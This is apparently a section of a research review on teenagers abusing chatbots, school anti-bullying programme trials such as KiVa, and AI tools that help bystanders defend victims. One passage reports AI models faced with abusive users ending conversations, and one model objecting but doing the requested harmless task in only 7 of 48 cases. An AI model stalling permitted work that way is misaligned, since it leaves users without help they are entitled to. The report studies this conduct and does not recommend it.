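Pál and colleagues' two main analyses seem to give opposite results for how victimisation relates to chatbot abuse. The first, a regression, estimated how each factor relates to abuse when the others stay the same. In it, more victimisation seemed to go with less abuse (coefficient −0.255). The second, a mediation analysis, tested whether victimisation links social anxiety to chatbot abuse. In this analysis, more victimisation went with more abuse (standardised coefficient 0.327).

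The regression also included an interaction between bullying and victimisation, with a coefficient of 0.022. This means that the effect of victimisation depends on how much the person bullies others:

Effect of one more point of victimisation = −0.255 + 0.022 × bullying score

The figure of −0.255 is the effect at a bullying score of zero. If the researchers used raw scores, as the group averages suggest, nobody could have scored zero, because the bullying scale starts at 8. At 8, the effect is about −0.08, which is close to zero. It reaches zero at a score of about 11.6, just below the sample's average of 12, and is +0.12 at the cutoff for being a bully, about 16.9.

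The same problem affects the finding that bullying alone did not predict chatbot abuse. That result applies to someone with a victimisation score of zero, which was also impossible, so it doesn't contradict the table, where bullies who were not victims scored well above uninvolved people.

The mediation analysis did not include bullying. Of the 54 people with high victimisation scores, 25 were also bullies. Based on the table, all 54 averaged about 10.5 for chatbot abuse, compared with 7.3 for everyone else, but the 29 who were only victims averaged 6.7. Victimisation looks like a cause of abuse in this analysis largely because it overlaps with bullying.

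The study gives no evidence that a pupil who is only a victim is likely to abuse a chatbot. Omar is more likely to, because he is bullied but also torments a smaller boy. Even in his case, the study can't show what led to what, because the researchers questioned everyone only once.

### Children who attacked a robot

In *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*, Brščić, Kidokoro and colleagues observed how children treated a robot in an Osaka shopping mall. The robot politely asked anyone in its way to step aside. Some children blocked it on purpose, kicked it and punched it, and a few times a child hit its head with a bottle. One child called it an idiot eight times, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Children Beating Up Robot Inspires New Escape Maneuver System*.

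Children abused the robot mainly when they were in groups with no adults nearby. The researchers therefore programmed it to estimate the risk of abuse and, when the risk was high, to move toward a more crowded area or someone taller than 1.4 metres.

Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues interviewed 23 of the children who had seriously abused the robot, all aged 5 to 9. Most had been curious about its reactions or had enjoyed abusing it. IEEE Spectrum reported that 74% described the robot as humanlike and only 13% as machine-like, and that half believed their behaviour was stressful or painful for it. Many of them, then, abused the robot without thinking of it as a mere object, and its lifelike reactions may have been part of what they enjoyed. However, the sample was small, and the children were young and answering an adult's questions just after misbehaving, so their answers are weak evidence of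 their motives.

In *Process of Escalating Robot Abuse in Children*, Yamada, Kanda and Tomita analysed 40 hours of data that included 363 children who physically abused a robot. Children tended to copy the level of abuse they saw, whether mild or physical. The abuse tended to escalate when other children joined in or encouraged it, as helpers and reinforcers do in classroom bullying.

Teenagers usually type to a chatbot without such an audience, unless they pass the phone around or post screenshots. Groups don't always encourage abuse. In the Singapore classrooms described earlier, pupils behaved better in groups because classmates would alert the teacher, whereas the mall had no teacher to alert.

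Seeing a machine as a social being can also make people kinder to it. Brogan's *Humans protect AI bots from playtime exclusion, finds Imperial study* describes a study at Imperial College London in which people playing Cyberball with an AI bot sympathised with it and protected it when another player left it out. In *How low can you still go?*, Pagliaro, Teresi and Ballone (2025) found that people who watched an exclusion responded the same way whether the excluded player was a human or a robot.

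### Practice, outlet or neither

Parents who find their child tormenting a chatbot may worry that classmates will be next. In *Voices that Care Differently*, Chin and Yi (2022) warn that such abuse may be reinforced and transferred to real life if nobody handles it properly. Pál and colleagues describe how this could happen. If insulting a chatbot relieves tension or restores a feeling of control, the person becomes more likely to do it again. They can also repeat it as often as they like, because a chatbot can't punish them or damage their reputation.

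Venting anger tends to increase later aggression, even when the target can't feel anything. Pál and colleagues reject the idea that teenagers who take out their anger on a chatbot will then leave their classmates alone, because research has consistently failed to support it. This is a good reason not to recommend chatbot abuse as therapy, but it doesn't establish that one bad-tempered evening with a chatbot makes a teenager more dangerous at school.

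Abusing chatbots may also not increase or reduce aggression at all, and only reveal aggression that was already there. The results for bullies and bully-victims fit this explanation as well as they fit the idea that chatbot abuse is practice for bullying people, since people who already bully others might abuse chatbots more even if doing so never changed them.

The difference in profanity between Cleverbot and human partners also shows that people adapt to their listener. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* cites another study in which people were more aggressive towards a human partner when they believed the partner was a bot. Someone who is ruder to a bot can presumably still be polite to a classmate. This may be less true of bully-victims, who often have trouble regulating their emotions.

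Motive probably matters too. A pupil who swears at a homework chatbot to see how it responds, or because it keeps giving wrong answers, is not obviously practising bullying. Repeatedly threatening and humiliating a character, especially one with a classmate's name, looks much more like practice. The worry therefore seems strongest for teenagers who already bully people, and weak for the many who are occasionally rude to a chatbot.

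A stronger test would follow the same people over time. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* used a randomised design to examine how talking to a companion chatbot affects people's social lives, focusing on how humanlike users think the chatbot is. However, companionship may have different effects from abuse. Findings about adults may also not apply well to teenagers, who see their classmates every day and often care a great deal about their opinions.

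Researchers could randomly vary how a chatbot responds when a teenager abuses it, then ask classmates whether that teenager's behaviour towards them has changed. This design avoids randomly assigning students to abuse a chatbot every night, which no researcher should do.

### What a chatbot can say back

In *A Crowd-based Evaluation of Abuse Response Strategies in Conversational Agents*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2019) had people rate chatbots' replies to verbal abuse. Polite refusals consistently scored well, while opinions of some other replies varied with the rater's age and the severity of the abuse. The ratings measure what onlookers consider appropriate, which may differ from what stops the abuser.

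In *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents' Response Strategies against Offensive Users* (2021), Li, Soylu and Manning tested several ways for a chatbot to answer offensive remarks. Their chatbot used these responses on Amazon's Alexa for three months in 2020. The table shows how often users then made another offensive remark.

| Type of reply | Example | Conversations with another offence |
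|---|---|---|
| Asking why | "Why did you say that?" | 95% |
| Avoiding the subject | "I'd rather not talk about that." | 92% |
| Objecting, then changing the subject | "I don't think we should be talking about that… who's your favorite musician?" | 47% |
| Avoiding, then changing the subject | "I'd rather not talk about that. So, who's your favorite musician?" | 47% |
| Sympathising, then changing the subject | "Sorry to disappoint. So, who's your favorite musician?" | 43% |

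Changing the subject made by far the biggest difference, perhaps because it gave the user something else to answer. Adding the user's name to replies that avoided and changed the subject lowered the rate to 41%, but only some users had given a name, and they may already have been better behaved.

Objecting neither increased nor reduced repeat offences when the chatbot also changed the subject. That is a good argument for objecting, since it did no harm by this measure and tells the user that the remark was wrong. Li and colleagues warn that if a chatbot never points out abuse, users may come to think that it will go unnoticed in real life too.

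The poor result for asking why seems to count against asking Lena why she wants to hurt Omar. Her situation is different, because she wants something from the chatbot and has a reason to answer, while many Alexa users probably wanted only a reaction. The result is still a reason to test the advice on real teenagers. The study wasn't such a test, since it didn't record ages and more than half of the offensive remarks were sexual.

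Apologising looks less promising. Zeng and colleagues found hostile phrases in 3.2% of the messages that followed an apology from the model, compared with 1.7% of other messages. Chatbots often apologise after making a mistake, so the mistake may have caused some of the anger. However, more than half of the actual apologies they checked only deflected the complaint, which could itself irritate users. Correcting a wrong homework answer is likely to calm a frustrated pupil more than another apology would.

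*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) describes chatbots that encouraged people who had posted toxic comments to reflect on what they had written. About a fifth of the conversations involved trolling or hostility. The chatbots usually stayed calm and kept encouraging reflection. This helped redirect some conversations, but in many others the person gave up and left.

*How should my chatbot interact?* (2019), a survey of chatbot design, mentions a school chatbot that warned pupils who repeatedly harassed it that it would report further abuse to their teacher. It is unclear whether it ever did. Pupils would soon ignore the warning if the chatbot never acted on it, but reporting them might discourage others from confiding in it about being bullied. The survey also cites an argument that ignoring abuse encourages worse abuse and undermines a chatbot that is supposed to act as a tutor.

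### Ending the conversation

In August 2025 Anthropic gave two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the ability to end abusive conversations in its consumer apps. *Anthropic Gives Claude Power to End Harmful Conversations and Protect 'Model Welfare'* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the feature was for "rare, extreme" cases. The main reason was to protect the model's possible welfare, which applies whether or not ending a chat improves the user's behaviour. Anthropic said it was unsure whether models can have welfare but was looking for easy ways to reduce the risk, according to ETCentric's *New Anthropic Safety Updates Focus on Claude's Well-Being* (2025).

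Models differ widely in how they react when a user keeps insulting them. In *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models harmless tasks, such as coding or planning, while scripted user messages grew more abusive over five turns. Each model went through 48 of these conversations. By the last turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had declared the conversation over in half of them, typically with a short goodbye that didn't mention the insults. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 31%, and four models never did.

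Claude Fable 5 was one of those four. It objected to the user's behaviour in 47 of its 48 final replies and offered further help in all 48, but it worked on the task in only 7. Grok 4.5 kept working in 44. These tests, from July 2026, involved no real users, so they can't show which reaction reduces abuse. They also measured only what the models wrote, not whether an app would have closed the chat.

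Permanently ending a conversation carries a particular risk when the user is a teenager. If Pál and colleagues' findings hold at that age, many of those who abuse chatbots most will be bully-victims, whom classmates have already mistreated. The Connect 4 experiment suggests that rejection by a machine can lower self-esteem. If a chatbot ends its conversation with Omar, he might learn that insults have consequences, but he might also feel rejected again.

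A better default would be for the chatbot to object once, stop responding to the insults, and offer to continue with something specific, such as the homework question the teenager came with. If he keeps insulting it, the chatbot can pause the conversation and tell him how to resume. When his messages suggest that somebody is hurting him, it should ask about that before pausing, because the abuse may be the first sign to an adult or a program that he is in trouble.

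## Trials of school anti-bullying programmes

Anyone who proposes a chatbot to prevent bullying should compare it with the programmes that schools already run. More than a hundred controlled studies have compared schools or classes that get such a programme with similar ones that do not. On average, the programmes reduce bullying modestly, though the effects may be weaker for teenagers than for younger children.

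### How much the programmes achieve

The standard reference is the meta-analysis *Effectiveness of school-based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization*, in which Hannah Gaffney, Maria Ttofi and David Farrington pooled the results of 100 evaluations from 2016 or earlier. The programmes reduced bullying by about 18–19% and victimisation by about 15–16%. The review covers only face-to-face bullying.

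The percentages come from odds ratios, which are easy to misread. The odds of being a victim are the number of children who are victims divided by the number who are not. If 20 children in 100 are victims, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Gaffney and colleagues found an odds ratio of 1.244 for victimisation, so the odds were 1.244 times as high without a programme as with one:

Odds with a programme = 0.25 ÷ 1.244 = 0.201

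Odds of 0.201 correspond to about 17 victims in 100 children, three fewer than without the programme, or about one fewer in a class of 30. For bullying others, the odds ratio was 1.309. If 10 children in 100 bully, a programme with that effect would reduce that to about 8.

Results varied widely between evaluations. The largest effects came from studies that compared pupils with those who had been the same age at the same school before the programme started. In such studies, the effects of anything else that changed at the school in the meantime are attributed to the programme. The evaluations also relied heavily on pupils' own reports. After a term of anti-bullying lessons, pupils may be less willing to admit to bullying, which would make a programme look more effective than it is, but they may also be better at recognising bullying, which would have the opposite effect.

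*What Works for Whom in School-Based Anti-bullying Interventions?* (Hensums, de Mooij and colleagues, 2022) analysed raw data from ten studies, covering 39,793 pupils aged 5 to 20. On average, programmes lowered the odds of victimisation by 23% and the odds of bullying others by 12%. Among children under 12, the odds of bullying others fell by 29%, but among older pupils the published coefficients imply an odds ratio of almost exactly 1, which means no effect. The reduction in victimisation did not differ significantly by age, so programmes may still have protected some teenagers.

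Hensums and colleagues suggest that adolescents bully for status more than children do and are less willing to accept adult authority. They still found the age difference in almost every reanalysis that left out one study. However, only 13 of the 36 research teams they approached shared their data, and much of the sample comes from one programme, Finland's KiVa.

*Effectiveness of bullying prevention-associated interventions among children and adolescents* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent synthesis, but a less helpful one. It combines 30 meta-analyses covering 766 studies, and every statistically significant result favoured the programmes. Music had the largest effect and martial arts also ranked highly, but these rankings compare programmes that different researchers tried on different children with different measures. A school would be taking a big risk if it replaced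 its anti-bullying policy with a music programme on this evidence.

### Programmes against cyberbullying

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Interventions to Decrease Cyberbullying*, by Joshua Polanin and colleagues, combined 50 studies with 45,371 participants. It found small but statistically significant reductions in cyberbullying perpetration, according to *Bullying and Cyberbullying in Childhood and Adolescence* (2026). *Violence Prevention*, a finding by the American public health task force CPSTF, relied on a different review, of randomised trials, and concluded that programmes focused on cyberbullying reduce both perpetration and victimisation.

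*Review and Meta-Analysis of Cyberbullying Interventions*, the final report on Polanin's project, also covers programmes that were not specifically about the internet, including programmes against violence in general and programmes to improve the atmosphere in a school. Including them is reasonable if most pupils who bully online also bully offline, as Olweus observed.

Two newer syntheses had conflicting results for in-person bullying and cyberbullying. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of the Effectiveness of Whole-school Interventions* (2025) found that programmes to improve adolescents' mental health and prevent risky behaviour lowered the odds of being cyberbullied by 25% but had no significant effect on bullying in person. In *Effects of bystander interventions on school bullying*, Bezerra, Florêncio and colleagues (2026) found that programmes involving bystanders reduced traditional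 bullying but had no significant effect on cyberbullying perpetration.

The second result is weak evidence that bystander programmes fail online, because it rests on two studies and is compatible with anything from a 39% reduction to a 40% increase. All 23 studies in the review came out by 2020, before ChatGPT existed, so a programme that taught pupils not to forward cruel pictures may have done nothing to prepare them for apps that generate such pictures.

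### How KiVa works

KiVa is the best-studied programme that works through bystanders. It comes from Finland, is meant for pupils aged 7 to 15 and builds on the research on participant roles. It is supposed to work in three steps:

1. Lessons teach the whole class to recognise bullying, feel for the victim and respond safely.
2. Classmates stop rewarding the bully and start supporting the victim.
3. Bullying becomes a poor way to gain status, so the bully has less reason to continue.

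*The effects and costs of an anti-bullying program (KiVa)* (Bowes, Babu and colleagues, 2024) describes the UK version of the programme. Teachers usually give a 45-minute lesson every fortnight throughout the school year. Pupils discuss bullying, act out scenes, watch videos and play online games linked to the lessons. Staff who supervise breaks wear high-visibility vests, and schools put posters in the corridors and give parents a guide.

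In Lena's class, the lessons could succeed even if nobody confronted her. The two girls who laugh at her imitation of Omar could stop laughing, and another pupil could sit with him at lunch. Either change would shrink Lena's audience and would be much less risky for the pupils involved than telling her to stop.

KiVa deals with individual cases separately. Once a school's team of two or three trained staff has confirmed that bullying took place, they talk to the children involved, following a structured script. One to two weeks later, they meet the children individually to check that things have improved and that any promises to stop have been kept. The script should make the response depend less on which teacher handles the case.

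### KiVa in Finland and the UK

The first large trial, reported in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of the KiVa Antibullying Program* (2011), randomly assigned 78 Finnish schools, with 8,237 pupils aged 10 to 12, to use KiVa or serve as a comparison. After nine months, the KiVa pupils had improved more on 7 of 11 measures, according to the entry *KiVa Antibullying Program* in Blueprints, a registry of evaluated programmes.

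*The Effectiveness of the KiVa Bullying Prevention Program in Wales, UK* gives the Finnish trial's odds ratios as 0.68 for victimisation and 0.82 for bullying others, where a ratio below 1 means lower odds with KiVa than without it. The effects were slightly stronger, at 0.55 and 0.78, when classmates rather than the pupils themselves reported who was involved, which makes it less likely that KiVa merely taught bullies to deny what they did.

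Finland then introduced KiVa nationally. *Going to Scale*, a non-randomised study of about 150,000 pupils in 888 schools, found that bullying and victimisation fell in the first nine months. Trials in the Netherlands and Italy also found less victimisation, but one in Wales found no effect.

The latest UK trial is the largest randomised trial of KiVa so far. Bowes and colleagues recruited 118 primary schools in England and Wales and analysed pupils whose average age was just under nine. They counted pupils as victims if they reported being bullied at least two or three times a month.

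| | Victims at the start | Victims a year later |
|---|---|---|
| KiVa schools | 20.3% | 17.7% |
| Other schools | 21.6% | 20.7% |

At the end, the KiVa schools had three fewer victims per hundred pupils, but they had also started with slightly fewer. After adjustment for this and other differences, the odds ratio was 0.87, or about two fewer victims per hundred, with an uncertainty range of about 0.5 to 4 fewer.

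The next table puts the main estimates on the same footing. In each case, 20 pupils in 100 would be victims without a programme.

| Source of the estimate | Odds ratio | Victims per 100 pupils with a programme |
|---|---|---|
| UK trial of KiVa | 0.87 | 17.9 |
| Gaffney and colleagues, 100 evaluations | 0.80 | 16.7 |
| Hensums and colleagues, ten studies | 0.77 | 16.1 |
| Finnish trial of KiVa | 0.68 | 14.5 |

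The UK trial took place during the pandemic, when many staff and pupils were absent, and it measured the results after less than a full school year of lessons. Both could explain why the effect was smaller than in Finland. British schools were also already required to have anti-bullying policies, so the comparison schools were doing some anti-bullying work too.

Fewer pupils in KiVa schools reported being bullied, but no fewer reported bullying others. Bullies may have picked on fewer victims, or too few pupils may have admitted to bullying for the trial to detect a change. Teachers in KiVa schools also reported fewer problems between pupils, which Bowes and colleagues take as support for the main finding. But the teachers knew their school was using KiVa, and this difference was no longer significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

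KiVa adds little to a school's spending, partly because it replaces lessons the school would have given anyway. The added cost was £20.78 per pupil in the first year and £1.65 per pupil in each year after that. A company offering a chatbot as a low-cost alternative would have to compete with the £1.65 figure.

### Do trained bystanders step in?

Many programmes train pupils to defend victims. Bezerra and colleagues summarise an earlier meta-analysis by Polanin and two colleagues, which pooled 12 studies with 12,784 participants and found that such programmes increased defending by 0.20 standard deviations. The average pupil in a programme was therefore more inclined to defend a victim than about 58% of pupils without one. The effect was larger among high school students (0.43) than among younger pupils (0.14), which is encouraging because programmes have a weaker effect on bullying by teenagers.

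Bezerra and colleagues found no significant effect on defending when they pooled results, but their main estimate used only three studies because the others measured defending too differently to combine. Individually, 7 of 15 studies found a significant improvement. An analysis of two studies found no significant increase in asking an adult for help.

Yet the same review found that programmes with a bystander component lowered the risk of bullying others by 25% and the risk of victimisation by 37%. The researchers rated the evidence for both results as high-certainty, which seems generous because each result rests on three studies and the victimisation estimate is compatible with almost no effect. One of the three victimisation studies scored 4 out of 28 on the review's quality checklist. The review also omits the large UK trial of KiVa.

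If bullying falls while defending does not rise, pupils may be helping by no longer encouraging the bully. Blueprints reports that pupils in the Finnish trial joined in bullying and encouraged bullies less often. They also became more confident about defending victims, whereas British pupils became less confident even as their empathy rose. The British pupils may have learned how hard defending is, but Bowes and colleagues want other researchers to replicate the finding before anyone relies on it.

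Software has a poor record of increasing defending. Bezerra and colleagues included three programmes that pupils used on a computer. Two were games, tested in studies with a low risk of bias, and neither significantly increased defending. The third, *FearNot!*, did increase it, but its study scored only 5 out of 28 for quality.

### Which parts help and which can backfire

Most programmes combine lessons, rules, letters home and other measures, so it is hard to tell which of them matter. *What works in anti-bullying programs?*, also by Gaffney and colleagues, compared programmes that had a particular component with programmes that lacked it. Bullying fell more when programmes had any of the following:

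- a whole-school approach
- an anti-bullying policy
- classroom rules
- information for parents
- informal involvement of peers
- work with victims.

The only programme components associated with larger reductions in victimisation were information for parents and informal peer involvement. *Development and evaluation of a school-based bullying prevention program (Bullying&You)* (2025) describes the first as letters or leaflets sent home and the second as discussions in class or in groups. Programmes with more components did not do better than those with fewer.

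These components were not assigned at random, so a school that sends letters home may also differ in other ways, such as having a more committed head. The findings have also changed over time. *What works in preventing bullying* (Ttofi and Farrington, 2009) credited parent training, better playground supervision and disciplinary methods, among other components, with reducing bullying. Hensums and colleagues later found that pupils who were already frequent bullies bullied more after programmes with playground supervision or school assemblies than after programmes without them.

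Hensums and colleagues suggest that public attention to bullying might humiliate a bully into seeking revenge, or confirm a reputation for power that the bully enjoys. They also offer a less worrying explanation, that bullies who had learned what counts as bullying may have reported more of it. Supervision may still prevent bullying by everyone else.

The evidence on teacher training is more favourable but less precise. The Australian Government's *Final Report from the Anti-Bullying Rapid Review* (2025) links training to lower rates of bullying and notes that many teachers feel unprepared to deal with it. In a study it cites, most Australian primary teachers named lack of time as a major barrier, which training would not fix.

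Schemes that give pupils responsibility for helping other pupils have had mixed results. In the studies that Bezerra and colleagues reviewed, a short programme for American primary pupils increased defending of victims. Another programme, which trained pupils who occasionally bullied to act as advocates for their peers, reduced bullying but did not increase defending. An Italian befriending scheme had no significant effect on defending, bullying or victimisation.

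*What Works in Violence Prevention Among Young People?* (2020) describes a review of 16 evaluations, five of which had mixed results that included harmful effects. This is a reason to measure bullying after introducing any new programme.

A programme can reduce bullying on average while leaving some children worse off. If Omar is one of five victims in his class, he can see that the problem isn't only him, but if the bullying stops for the other four, he may conclude that it is. Hensums and colleagues cite earlier studies in which programmes worked less well for the most severely affected children, or harmed other aspects of their development. In their own data, pupils who were already victims benefited more than others, though that result depended on which studies they included. It also covers only how often pupils were bullied, not how those who were still bullied felt.

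### Punishment and repair

Some contributors to the Australian review wanted schools to suspend or expel bullies. The review concluded that punishment alone is the least effective way to change behaviour, because it leaves the causes untouched and can drive a pupil out of education. It also concluded that punishment is sometimes appropriate, particularly when combined with work on the causes and on relationships. Its sources include a systematic review of school policies and an exploratory study of schools' own views. Neither is a trial that randomly assigned schools to punish bullies or not, so the case against zero tolerance is weaker than the review's wording suggests.

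The review supports restorative practice, in which the pupils involved meet to acknowledge what happened and agree how to repair the harm, but only if the meeting is safe, everyone gives informed consent, and a trained person runs it. Pupils need not become friends. They may agree to leave each other alone, or the school may keep them apart. These conditions matter because a forced meeting would give Lena another chance to intimidate Omar, with a teacher urging him to accept her apology.

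Hensums and colleagues' findings seem to suggest the opposite. Programmes whose only discipline was non-punitive, such as encouraging bullies to feel empathy for the victim, had worse results than programmes with no discipline. But this result depended on a few individual studies, and the estimates were extremely imprecise. It also does not support punishment, because the comparison was with programmes that used no discipline. Programmes that combined punitive and non-punitive methods did not differ significantly from those with neither.

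The Australian review has stronger evidence about what families want from a school. Nearly half of the pupils and parents who had reported bullying felt that the school did nothing. Contributing to the review was voluntary, so people with bad experiences were probably overrepresented. Still, its recommendations would require few resources. It recommends that within two school days, a school should plan for the pupil's safety, act to prevent further harm and contact the people involved, even if the full investigation takes longer. Afterwards, the school should check on both the victim and the bully.

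### What could carry over to a chatbot

School anti-bullying programmes work mainly through teachers, lessons and classmates, so applying their results to chatbots is an inference. That inference is most plausible for measures that help one pupil at a time.

| In schools | What a chatbot could do | Why the effect may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Staff act within two school days | Ask at once whether the pupil is safe | It can't stop the bully the next morning |
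| Parents receive information about bullying | Help the pupil plan what to tell a parent | The pupil may never have the conversation |
| Programmes include work with victims | Listen, and help the pupil prepare for the next encounter | Staff can change seating or supervision as well |
| Staff check again after one to two weeks | Ask later whether things have improved | The pupil may not return to the chatbot |

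Even these comparisons are inexact, because the trials tested letters to all parents, which inform a mother whether or not her son wants to talk. A chatbot that tells Omar to speak to his mother still leaves him to start the conversation, which is the hardest part. The chatbot would be more useful if it offered to help him with the first sentence instead of repeating the advice.

Support should also continue after the first conversation. Bezerra and colleagues describe a support group for victims that reduced victimisation only temporarily. Victims may not recover even when bullying falls. *From Exposure to Psychological Harm* (2026) reports only a small average improvement in mental health at the end of programmes, and the UK trial found no improvement in emotional problems.

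Pupils could also misuse a chatbot that passed reports to their school. Australian pupils told the review that they feared retaliation if they asked for help, and anonymous online reporting can reduce that fear. But teachers said that a minority of pupils used such tools for petty complaints or revenge. Lena could report Omar for the same reasons, perhaps with a convincing account that a chatbot had helped her write. Staff would have to investigate whether the incident had happened before acting, as KiVa teams do.

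The parts of a programme that change a class are much harder to transfer to a chatbot. It has no standing among Lena's classmates, and it can't set a rule the class has agreed on, watch the playground or separate two pupils. It also should not try to replace a restorative meeting. If it helped Lena write an apology and she sent it at once, Omar would have no say in whether he heard from her.

Chatbots may have the same difficulty with teenagers as school programmes do. A 14-year-old who ignores a teacher's lecture on kindness has little reason to accept one from an app. A chatbot could follow the suggestion by Hensums and colleagues by appealing to Lena's wish to be funny and popular, and helping her achieve it without bullying anyone. No trial described here tested that approach with a chatbot.

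A company that claims its chatbot prevents bullying would need a large trial to prove it. To detect a fall from 20 to 18 victims per hundred pupils, which is about what KiVa achieved in the UK, researchers would need roughly 6,000 pupils in each group if they assigned pupils individually. They would need more if they assigned whole schools, because pupils at the same school tend to have similar experiences. A pilot with a few hundred enthusiastic users could show that pupils like the chatbot, but would almost certainly be too small to show whether fewer of them were bullied.

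## Experiments with chatbots as bystanders

School programmes try to get onlookers to defend victims, with mixed success. Researchers have begun to test whether AI could help by replying to bullies, drafting comments for other people to post, or letting people practise with simulated classmates. Most of these experiments involve adults, and few measure what participants do outside the laboratory. Other experiments involve private conversations in which only one of the people in a conflict describes it to a chatbot.

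### Five steps from noticing to acting

In the late 1960s the social psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley studied why people who witness an emergency often do nothing. One reason is that each bystander assumes somebody else will help. In their model, a bystander has to complete five steps before helping, and kind people can get stuck at any of them. According to research cited in *A Piece of Theatre* (2024), adolescents who witness cyberbullying have difficulty with almost every step.

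Suppose Lena posts a recording of herself imitating Omar's stammer in the class group chat, and a classmate opens the chat an hour later.

| Step | What the classmate has to do | How a chatbot might help | How it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the event | Spot the recording among 80 other messages | Point it out | It flags harmless banter as well |
| See that it is serious | Realise that Omar isn't in on the joke | Mention that this is the fourth such post this month | It has no record of what happens offline |
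| Accept responsibility | Decide not to leave it to others | Ask what the classmate wants to do | The classmate leaves it to the chatbot |
| Know how to help | Think of something to say | Suggest wording | The wording sounds fake |
| Act | Object, comfort Omar or tell a teacher | Offer practice beforehand | Lena turns on the classmate |

The kind of help worth building depends on where bystanders get stuck. A tool that suggests wording helps a pupil who wants to object but can't find the words, but not one who scrolled past the recording of the bullying.

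The model also fits emergencies better than it fits bullying. A stranger collapsing in the street is a single event, but Lena has been mocking Omar all term in front of classmates who will see her again tomorrow. One of them could complete the first four steps and still reasonably decide that speaking up isn't worth the risk of becoming her next target.

### An AI that answers the bully itself

The most direct approach is for an AI to reply to Lena in the group chat. There is little research on this. *Social Media Co-pilot*, by Zou, Yang and colleagues, briefly describes the closest experiment, which was run by Ueda and colleagues. Younger adolescents played an online ball game designed to resemble a setting where cyberbullying is likely. After a chatbot took the victim's side, participants defended the victim more. The chatbot could only choose from a few prewritten lines, so a modern one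 might do better or say something worse.

Other evidence is less direct. In *Lilo*, Elbaum, Malik and colleagues (2026) mention a robot that stepped into live conflicts between young children and prompted them to resolve these more constructively. But unlike in bullying, both children in a quarrel over a toy may have a fair point, and neither need be weaker than the other. Research on public replies to hateful posts (counterspeech) has had mixed results. In some of this research, replies that a language model tailored to the post did no better than simpler, generic ones.

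An AI has to recognise bullying before it can answer a bully, and current detectors raise many false alarms. In *Context-Aware Detection and Victim-Centered Response Generation for Online Harassment in Private Messaging*, Lu, Ishfaq and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on Instagram messages donated by 26 adolescents aged 12 to 18, some of whom had a history of suicidal thoughts or attempts. The detector read the 50 messages before each one it judged, and a second model checked every message the first flagged.

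| | The detector flagged it | The detector did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment, according to people | 24 | 16 |
| Not harassment | 109 | 7,376 |

Only 18% of the flagged messages were harassment, even though the detector wrongly flagged just 1.5% of the harmless ones. About one message in 190 was harassment, so even a small error rate on the rest produced more false alarms than there were real cases. The second check had already cut the false alarms from 156 to 109, but the researchers suspect that it also made the system miss some less explicit harassment, such as a message about having loathed someone for years.

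People also found the task hard. Two labellers gave the same answer for 97% of messages, but mainly because nearly all the messages were obviously harmless. Their agreement was only 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Better software can't remove all the false alarms if people disagree this much about which messages to flag.

Looking for patterns over time should help detect bullying, since it is usually repeated. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media*, criticize most technical research for still assessing posts one at a time. But two friends who insult each other for fun may also do it every day, so repetition alone would not distinguish their joking from bullying.

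How much a false alarm matters depends on what the software does next. If it publicly rebukes two friends for joking, it embarrasses them, and after a few such mistakes the class will probably ignore it. Privately asking the recipient whether the message bothered them wastes a few seconds if nothing was wrong. An AI in a group chat should therefore ask privately first, although some victims will say they are fine when they aren't.

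An AI that always answers Lena might also lead her classmates to leave the defending to software. This is a serious worry because people also fail to help in emergencies when they assume someone else will. The experiment by Ueda and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, since participants who saw a chatbot defend a victim did more defending themselves. But one session of a game can't show what a class would do after six months with an automatic defender. Researchers could run a longer test on a mock social network, with an AI that objects to some cruel comments before participants see them and doesn't respond to others. If participants objected less often where the AI had already objected, the worry would be justified.

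### Drafting a comment for someone else to post

When a tool only suggests words, a person decides whether to use them and can ignore a false alarm. Qin, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built one called EmojiGen, described in *Leveraging AI for Direct Bystander Intervention Against Cyberbullying*. The user picks an emoji, such as an angry face or a hug, and a language model turns it into a short comment that fits the post. The user can then publish, edit or discard the comment.

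The experiment involved 90 adults with an average age of 27, all of whom had said that they usually ignored cyberbullying or did no more than report or dislike it. They believed they were trying out a new social network, and nobody told them to intervene. Each participant spent about ten minutes browsing nine posts, every one of which had one cruel comment among neutral and friendly ones. Half had EmojiGen, and the other half had to write any comments themselves.

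| Average per participant | With EmojiGen | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Comments supporting a victim | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Comments confronting a bully | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| Confidence in defending (1–7) | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Feeling that they knew how to help (1–7) | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| Anxiety about stepping in (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.9 |
| Sense of personal responsibility (1–7) | 4.5 | 4.1 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one in responsibility. The first two rows count actual comments, so this study measured behaviour, though only on a mock platform.

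The figure for supportive comments probably overstates how often people defended victims. The researchers counted 326 of the 337 comments under victims' posts as support. A compliment on a new dress may well comfort someone whose dress a stranger has just mocked, but the person who wrote it might not have noticed the mockery. EmojiGen makes every kind of comment easier to write, so some of the increase may be ordinary friendliness. Comments that confronted the bully are clearer evidence of defending, because their writers must have read the cruel remark.

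Qin and colleagues suggest that AI can help people with the fourth step, knowing how to help, even if they don't feel more responsible. Their sense of responsibility didn't fall either, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that people will leave defending victims to software. But the study didn't take EmojiGen away afterwards, so it can't show whether people would have kept commenting without it.

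Participants published about 70% of the drafts unchanged, but some found the drafts generic, and one said the AI "sounded really fake". This could be a bigger problem in a school. If five classmates used the same tool to support Omar, he might receive five similar cheerful comments and conclude that nobody had meant them. The experiment did not measure how victims or bullies reacted.

A few participants complained that they couldn't use EmojiGen to insult the bully. The restriction seems right, since an insult could turn a defender into another aggressor. The greater danger for teenagers is retaliation. The adults in the study used nicknames among strangers, whereas a pupil who publicly replies to Lena has to sit near her in class. EmojiGen makes it easier to speak up but doesn't reduce that risk, so a version for schools should offer to draft a private message to Omar as well as a public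 one to Lena.

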